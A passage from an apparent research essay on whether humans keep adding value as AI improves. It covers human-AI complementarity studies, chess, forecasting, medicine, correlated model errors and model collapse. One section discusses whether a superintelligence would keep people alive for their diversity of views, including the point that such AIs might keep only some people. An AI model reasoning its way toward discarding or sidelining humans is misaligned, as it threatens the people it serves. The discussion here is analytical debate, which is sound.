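An AI could still learn from some failures, and how much it learns depends on how much they surprise it. If it was 99% sure that a plan would fail, it learns almost nothing when the plan does fail. If it expected success, or had never considered the plan, it may learn a lot. A system can't easily produce such surprises by itself, because it tends to try what it already thinks of trying. KataGo's games against itself, for example, had not fixed its weakness to ring attacks. A person with unusual assumptions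 might try something that a medical AI would never have suggested, and the AI could learn from the failure.

Other failures take too long or do too much harm to repeat. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. An AI studying how a new drug affects the next generation might have to wait just as long, unless it could simulate human development very accurately. It also can't rerun 30 years of a country's history with a different pension system. It has to learn by comparing what different countries have done, which it couldn't do if they had all followed the same advice.

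These comparisons require people to do different things, but not always to disagree. A capable AI could assign different treatments to different hospitals, but only treatments it had thought of. People who believe in an alternative will try it without being told to. They are also likely to try harder to make it work, so their failure is better evidence against the idea than the failure of a half-hearted trial. Like the surgeons, however, they may learn less from the failure than the people watching them do.

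## How mixed groups perform as AI pulls ahead

Hundreds of experiments have measured how well people and AI systems do together, and whether the results look good depends on the comparison. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI help than without it. Complementarity is harder to achieve, because the person and AI together must also do better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI 90%, and the doctor using the AI 80%. The AI has augmented the doctor, raising their accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the doctor would have diagnosed more cases correctly by copying the AI's answers.

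Researchers often call complementarity "synergy", but some use that word for augmentation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI. The paper's synergy benchmark measures the gain over the person alone, so that result doesn't show whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

### Experiments on people working with AI

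The most thorough evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. Because the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text, the researchers converted all 370 results to a common scale, which gives the difference between two groups' scores in standard deviations.

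On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But combinations of people and AI did, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average covers two kinds of case with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone. The last two figures imply that the AI was about 1.3 standard deviations ahead of unassisted people, and that its help closed a little over half of that gap.

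One of the experiments shows both patterns. Its AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They judged only 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every AI verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

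People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who knows something the AI doesn't can still lower the overall score by overruling it when it is right. The shortfall therefore shows that people in these experiments usually did more harm than good when left in charge of a better AI, though they may still have had something useful to add.

People in these studies may have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one gave people a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the stronger of the two alone,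 compared with 0.17 worse in the other conditions. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. Results were best when people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, but few results came from such conditions.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could track learning from task to task, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful information about it. Doing so would remove the shortfall, but to beat the AI, people would also have to learn when to overrule it.

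The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published a review of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In these, people with AI help did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

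The shortfall was 0.23 in the first review and 0.35 in the second, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks were different, so this isn't good evidence that the shortfall is growing. The second review accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current models. The team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. An auditing agent built on another company's model found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30.

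Both reviews suggest that it matters how people and AI share the work. In the 2024 review, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between options. They did slightly better than either alone at creating something, though that gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments in that review had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 review found better results when there was some division of labour, but that finding is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

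These reviews compare different tasks at roughly the same time. To find out what happens to the human contribution as AI improves, we need to follow one task over many years.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record, because programs overtook the best human players decades ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 a machine called Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ points to ½.

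People working with computers could still outplay computers alone at that time. Also in 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers, which Kasparov described in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs using three computers at once won. Even Hydra was weaker than a strong player with an ordinary laptop.

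The amateurs were far weaker at chess than their own programs, so they can't have won by finding better moves themselves. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs to look very deeply into particular positions. A chess program must divide limited computing time among a huge number of possible continuations. Someone who can tell which continuations deserve more time can improve the program's play, even if they judge the resulting positions less well than it does.

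Mixed teams still seemed to have an advantage nine years later. In *Wired*, Kevin Kelly (2014) reported that they won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle, while programs playing alone won 42. These totals are only a rough guide, because they depend on how many entrants of each kind there were and whom they played.

Today people and chess programs work together mostly in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use any program, as long as they make the final decision themselves. Nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. Jon Edwards, who became world champion in 2022, won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew.

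The draws could occur even if people still improve their programs' play. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so when both sides are already close to perfect, even a real improvement will rarely change the result. Both sides in these games also have a human player, so if each person helps their program equally, the benefits cancel out. A direct test would pit a person using a program against the same program playing alone, with equal computing power.

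Such a test would need many games. Suppose a person's help raises the program's chance of winning a game from 1% to 3%. Over 16 games, the program would have a 61% chance of winning none with that help, compared with 85% without it. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 760 games with help and 760 without, and a single correspondence game can last more than a year.

Correspondence players say they help by planning further ahead than programs can and by finding openings that programs misjudge at first. In one game of the final, Edwards wanted to force the opponent to advance a pawn by one square. This took 38 moves, which Edwards had to arrange to avoid a draw under the rule that allows one after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Edwards said that no computer would have found the sequence. But that game also ended in a draw, so even if Edwards is right, the sequence didn't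 affect the result.

Chess research has mostly not tried to settle whether people working with AI outperform AI alone. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 lines of research published since 2023 and found relatively little work on collaboration between people and AI. They also warn that even if people play better with AI help, this does not show that the combination beats the AI alone.

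### Forecasting

In forecasting, AI has only recently caught up with the best people. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

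The comparison is indirect, however, because the institute last collected forecasts from the superforecasters in 2024 and extrapolates to estimate how they would have done on later questions. The estimate becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. It gives the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI "bots", hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

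| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less.

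*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December 2026, reports a lead of 0.26 points for the professionals, with a *p*-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. When Wilson ranked all the people and bots separately, professionals still took the top four places. They had taken nine of the top ten in the spring.

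Combining two forecasts should help most when they are about equally accurate. If a person's errors and an AI's are the same size and have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts of a quantity lowers the squared error by 20%. If the person's errors are a quarter larger at the same correlation, the best weighted average lowers the squared error by only 6% compared with the AI alone. Once the person's errors are two-thirds larger, their forecast adds nothing.

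The two teams may have had different strengths in the spring tournament. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they won. A direct test would combine the two teams' forecasts and compare the result with each team's own score, but Metaculus reports only the separate scores. The result would also depend on how the forecasts were combined. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the ten best, because weak and strong forecasters had equal weight.

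The closest thing to a direct test, a study of business forecasting, found no benefit from combining human and AI forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well people and language models predicted the performance of new ventures. Combining the forecasts of the best human expert and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than the model's alone. No other pairing of a person and a model produced a gain either. The people and models made their forecasts separately, so the result doesn't show what they could have done by discussing the ventures.

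A test with the roles reversed did find a benefit. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built an AI forecasting system and tested it on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. The AI was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but a combination of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, was more accurate than the prices alone.

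This is good evidence that a less accurate forecaster can improve a more accurate one, as the formula for combining forecasts predicts, but here the AI was the less accurate forecaster. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the AI did as well as superforecasters, adding the market price to its forecast did not improve it. The price also already combined many traders' views, so neither result shows how much one person could add to an AI that beats the market.

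AI help can still make people better forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which help from an AI made people more accurate even when the researchers had told the AI to be overconfident. This augmentation may well continue even once people no longer improve the AI's own forecasts.

### Medicine

Medical studies suggest that doctors' knowledge can improve an AI's diagnoses even when doctors use the AI poorly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the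 doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model would have done much better by submitting its answers.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) had a program make the final decision instead of the doctors. They gave five language models 2,133 written cases that doctors around the world had already diagnosed online, so the doctors never saw the models' answers. Each doctor or model supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The program combined these lists, giving a diagnosis more points if it was higher on a list or came from a more accurate source.

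Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding one doctor's list still improved the results of every model, and adding more doctors improved them further. When a model's list left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Across all cases, doctors included it 51% of the time, so the cases the models missed were also harder for doctors.

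The kinds of mistakes also mattered. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom shared the same wrong first choice, while two models did much more often. In a mixed group, the correct diagnosis could therefore get points from several lists while the remaining points were spread across different wrong ones. This is why mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models in the study by Zöller and colleagues.

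The improvement was smallest for the best model, which suggests that doctors will add less as models get better. The best model left out the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual doctor could have supplied it in at most about 13% of all cases. If a newer model left it out in only 5% of cases, and doctors knew the answer in the same share of those, a doctor could supply it in less than 2% of all cases. The share would probably be even lower, because the remaining cases would be harder. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

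Zöller and colleagues also think their results overstate the benefit in ordinary practice. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, which may have left out many of the simple, everyday cases that the AI and the doctor would usually both get right.

Trials with real patients tend to compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and did so without raising more false alarms. This is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it, and it matters more to patients than a score on written cases. But the trial had no group whose scans were read by AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists using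 AI did better than AI would have done by itself.

The wider medical literature has similar gaps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits for teams of people and AI. But they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

### How long people keep adding something

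How long people can contribute as AI improves seems to depend heavily on who combines the answers. When people have the final say, the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone as soon as the AI outperforms them. When a program combines answers that people and AI gave separately, people can still help after that point. Berger and colleagues note that gains from such statistical combinations are well documented. The medical study by Zöller and colleagues is an example, though the venture forecasts show that these combinations don't always work. The model by Amin and colleagues also predicts that a person who combines the answers badly will help only over a narrow range of AI ability.

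In 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, mixed teams were still winning more freestyle chess games than programs alone. That is a poor guide to how long people will keep contributing in other fields. The freestyle players were good at directing programs that had too little computing time, and that skill loses value as programs get better at directing themselves. AI has also improved much faster in forecasting, where the professionals were still winning easily a year before the summer 2026 tournament.

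These comparisons all need tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, with results that someone can score. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their 2024 review therefore left out tasks that people and AI can do only together. Much open-ended work may be like this. For example, a scientist might choose a problem that an AI would not have considered, and the AI might then solve it. Neither would have got the result alone, but an experiment that assigned them the problem would miss the scientist's contribution.

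Even within forecasting, the results cover only some kinds of question. AI matches top forecasters on questions such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts still think AI does worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers often need answers to conditional questions, but these answers are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won.

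People may be no better than AI in the areas where AI is weak. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it solved one. Averaging their forecasts would not have helped, because both had made the same mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar concern that people and AI may reach the same research conclusions because they rely on the same papers, data and assumptions.

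Measuring the human contribution to research directly would require giving scientists, AI systems and mixed teams the same broad aims, letting each choose its own problems, and waiting to see whose work proved useful. That could take ten years, and the AI systems would be obsolete long before the experiment ended.

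## Whether AI could supply the diversity itself

A very capable AI might benefit from other viewpoints and be able to get them from other AIs instead of people. That depends on how much AI systems can differ from one another and what it would take to make them differ in useful ways.

### Levy's argument and a reply

Levy (2016) argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that AIs far more intelligent than people would have reason to want people to flourish. Levy starts from the claim that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, the stock of techniques that each generation inherits and improves. In 1846 two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. Their crews were experienced and well equipped, but all died because they couldn't work out how to live there. About fifty years later, the explorer Roald Amundsen survived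 two winters on the island with skills he learned from the Netsilik Inuit.

Levy thinks AIs could develop a culture of their own, perhaps a more powerful one. But a culture improves partly through argument, which works better among people who really disagree. Most people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. This confirmation bias makes a scientist working alone a poor judge of their own theory. But when scientists favour different theories, each looks hard for faults in the others', so every theory gets a thorough test. If they all favour the same theory, nobody is motivated to find its faults, and discussion tends to make the group's views more extreme. Designers who removed confirmation bias from AIs might therefore make them worse at reasoning together.

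AIs could try to simulate a variety of opinions, but Levy suggests that it may be more efficient to use the variety that already exists among people. The AIs would then have a reason to keep people in conditions good enough to work on questions that interest the AIs. Levy expects people to be more useful if they don't fall too far behind, and thinks they might keep up by adopting the AIs' inventions.

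Levy doesn't consider the argument decisive, because a superintelligence might not need culture to solve problems, or its inventions might do people more harm than good. Levy also concedes that AIs might be able to simulate a kind of diversity that serves them better than real diversity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a reply on that last possibility. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants for the sake of argument that a diversity of perspectives might help even a superintelligence. But it argues that people would not be the best source of that diversity, because a superintelligence could build many kinds of AI that differed from one another more than people do and used much less energy.

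Both sides can therefore accept that diversity is valuable. Levy's argument depends on people being the source of useful disagreement that takes the fewest resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a superintelligence being able to build minds that make different mistakes from its own, using fewer resources than it takes to support people.

The reply is probably right about running costs. A modern AI chip uses around 1,000 watts and can serve many users at once, day and night. A human brain uses only about 20 watts, but the world economy uses an average of roughly 2,400 watts per person. People have the advantage of already existing, while someone would have to design the alternative minds. But the design is a one-off cost, because software can be copied.

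Levy's argument also gives AIs a reason to keep only some people. If people's errors on a question have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred people's estimates is as accurate as the average of 3.26 independent estimates, and the average of eight billion is as accurate as the average of 3.33. More people would be worth keeping if they knew about different things, but the argument still doesn't show that AIs would have a use for everyone.

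The design problem is harder to assess. An AI that doesn't know where its mistakes are could still train many systems in different ways and see which of their disagreements turn out to be justified, even though it couldn't directly design a mind that avoids those mistakes. The program that beat KataGo at Go is a small example, because its developers didn't know KataGo's weakness in advance.

### How often models make the same mistakes

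Existing models can't show what a superintelligence could build, but they can show whether useful variety appears without much effort. If it did, using models from several companies would be enough. The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that it isn't, because when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

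In the first dataset, how often two models agreed on wrong answers depended more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

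In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in a study of 130 models, that more accurate models were more alike. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The trend held after they subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models would show just by being accurate.

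*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) doesn't show that errors become more independent as models improve, though its results seem to suggest it. It tested 12 models on common-sense problems and found that the weaker ones shared the most failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual set of failures. But for each pair of models, it divided the number of problems both failed by the number at least one failed, and that ratio is naturally higher for models that fail often. Two models whose failures were independent would score 0.67 if each failed 80% of problems, but only 0.11 if each failed 20%.

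A more serious challenge is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models answer 200 easy questions correctly and each miss a random half of 200 hard ones. Each is wrong on 100 of the 400 questions, and both are wrong on about 50. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on only 25, and might conclude that the models had learned the same mistakes.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option also counted as a source of difficulty. The apparent similarity between models shrank a lot, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

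But the adjustment can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, the models appeared almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as hard. The similarity reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. If all existing models share a mistake, comparing them cannot show whether the question is hard or the models are alike.

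Asking the second model for another opinion today won't catch the 50 shared failures, whether the questions are hard or the models have learned the same mistakes. The cause does matter for choosing a better source, because a question that is hard for every language model may not be hard for people. On the tasks that Shi and colleagues collected, people's errors overlapped with a model's less than two leading models' errors overlapped with each other.

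Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how this overlap affects a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not have raised that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

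Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, and a panel of the best model from each family had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that ten people would supply four to six independent votes on the same questions. That comparison favours people, because an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had given it. A mistake that most people made would therefore have counted as correct, leaving only less common human errors to measure.

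Even when models from different families do err less alike, the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, that happens at a rate of

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

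If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In one test, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

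### Shared training or shared truth

Two models may also agree because they are both right. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave answers that were marked wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

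Those seven questions are an extreme selection, so they can't explain most of the shared errors in larger studies. But they show that models sometimes give similar answers because those answers are correct. Designers shouldn't want to remove that kind of similarity, and it will grow as models become more accurate. Perfect forecasters would all give the same answers, and diversity wouldn't improve them.

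Other similarities probably come from how developers build the models. Most language models learn from much of the same text, and many also learn from text that other models wrote. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. A different network design, Mamba, didn't appear to make errors much more diverse, which suggests that developers would also have to change the training data or training goals.

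Differences between models can be valuable even when one model is much smaller than the other. Goel and colleagues trained small "teacher" models on the right answers to a task, then trained larger "students" on the teachers' answers, mistakes included. This raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes had overlapped less with their teachers' mistakes. Goel and colleagues estimate that the students could have reached 86.3% by learning from correct answers alone, and 89.2% by combining that with everything their teachers knew.

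But AI systems may favour sources that resemble them. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI choosing which of several disagreeing AIs to believe might therefore discount those with the most to add.

### Sameness in open-ended answers

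Models respond alike even to requests that have no right answer, where agreement on the truth can't explain the similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models a hundred open-ended requests, such as to write a motto or a product description, and scored how close the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82, while unrelated replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The models sometimes used the same phrases. For example, two models from different companies began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but can't confirm either because the companies keep their training methods secret.

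Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to the same request will always have a lot in common. They found that pairs of replies with clearly different ideas still typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling replies alike. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than these pairs, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

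The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 81% of them, but the models also compared time to 36 other things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models can produce more ideas than they usually do.

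Neither team asked people to write metaphors about time, and many people might also have chosen a river. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

### One model many times, or many models

The easiest way to imitate a diverse group is to give one model several personas, for example by telling it to answer first as a lawyer and then as an engineer. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Assigning a role did not make the models more accurate. Choosing the best role for each question would have improved accuracy a lot, but the automatic methods tested for choosing one often did no better than picking at random. Metaculus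 also found little or no benefit from combining personas in two small forecasting trials.

We would expect this if a persona changes how a model approaches a question but not what it has learned. A model that has learned something false about contract law will probably make the same mistake whether it is told to answer as a lawyer or as an engineer. Changing the instructions may still provide enough diversity for brainstorming, where the aim is variety and a bad idea does little harm.

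Using several different models doesn't always help either. In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and a model then combines their answers into one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared this with drawing all the answers from the best model. Using only the best model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a common test of how well models respond to instructions. Including weaker models lowered the quality of the answers more than the extra variety improved it.

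Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same problem with voting. Across all 455 trios drawn from 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

Variety did help when Chen compared models of similar quality. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from six different models of roughly equal accuracy. A group of three answers from different models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a group of three from one model. On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage fell to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

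The larger obstacle is knowing which model to believe. The best of the 15 models answered 92.3% of the easier questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of them. Chen tested four programs that tried to pick the right model for each question. The most successful closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures, which may have been luck, and another chose the best overall model for every question. The models in this pool already differed in useful ways, but none of the programs could reliably tell which model was right on a given question.

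There are also questions that no model in a pool can answer. Chen gave a pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how many questions a pool can answer, because with enough models, one will probably guess right. The specialists who wrote those 10 questions presumably knew the answers, unless some of the official answers are wrong.

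### Teams that developers build to differ

The companies that built the models in these studies were all trying to make the best general-purpose assistant, and none was trying to make a model that failed in different places from the others. Developers who aim for differences have had better results.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions about real events. Mantic rewarded the model for giving a high probability to what happened. The model's score on new questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores zero.

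Mantic's trained model was also valuable because its forecasts differed from the other models'. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its own model and one each from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining them did little good. Removing Grok 4 hurt the combination most, followed by removing Mantic's model. Mantic seems to have chosen and scored the combination on the same questions, so another set of questions might favour a different mix.

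This is a good example of how a change in training can produce useful variety. Mantic took an existing model and rewarded it for something that most developers don't reward.

Chess provides a clearer test, because the developers set out to create variety. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) extended it into a team of players within one network and rewarded them for playing differently from one another. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as the original AlphaZero. The puzzles included positions associated with the mathematician Roger Penrose, which people judge easily but chess programs tend to misjudge.

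Different members of the team became good at different openings. Choosing the right player for each opening made the team about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 57% against it. None of these players had learned from human games. So at least in chess, diversity could still improve an AI that was far better than any person, and people didn't need to supply it.

Choosing among different answers is easier in chess than in most work, because a program can play thousands of games to find out which player handles an opening best. Where results are slow or unclear, an AI team might produce many different answers and still have no good way to choose among them. A team that included people would have the same difficulty.

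*Another Kind of Diversity*, an essay from Edge, proposes a more ambitious way to make AIs differ: place some of them in unfamiliar environments, such as the surface of the moon or the bottom of an ocean trench, and let them learn without human guidance. If they developed the same mathematical concepts as people, that would be evidence that people had not merely invented those concepts for their own purposes. Agreement between two models that read the same textbooks is much weaker evidence. AIs with separate experience would therefore be useful even when they agreed with everyone else. However, gathering that experience could take a long time and cost far more than retraining an existing model.

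### Copying between agents

A diverse team may become less diverse once its members can see one another's work. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. Their majority is then right about 94% of the time. If each of the other four instead copies the first agent's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the majority is right only about 83% of the time. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, so measuring individual accuracy would not reveal the problem.

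People may also think less independently after seeing another's answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers corrected fewer of its mistakes than people who worked without the suggestions.

Independence therefore depends on how agents work together as well as on how developers train them. Agents that answered before seeing one another's work would keep more of their differences, but they couldn't learn from one another or correct mistakes as they worked. Human communities face the same choice. In the simulations by Zollman and Wu, communities often did better in the long run when information spread more slowly.

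### Model collapse

People sometimes also argue that AI will continue to need humans because models get worse if they train on text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

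When models learn from other models' output, rare things disappear first. Suppose 1% of the sentences a model writes contain an unusual idiom, and the next model learns from 100 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the idiom. If none does, the next model never learns it, and neither does any model that learns only from its output. A larger sample slows the loss but doesn't prevent it, because small random changes in how often the idiom appears add up over generations.

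The problem is much less serious if developers keep the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data at every generation with adding new data to it. They worked out both cases exactly for a simple model that fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy data. When each generation's data replaces the last, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total and adds only 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The total error can then never exceed

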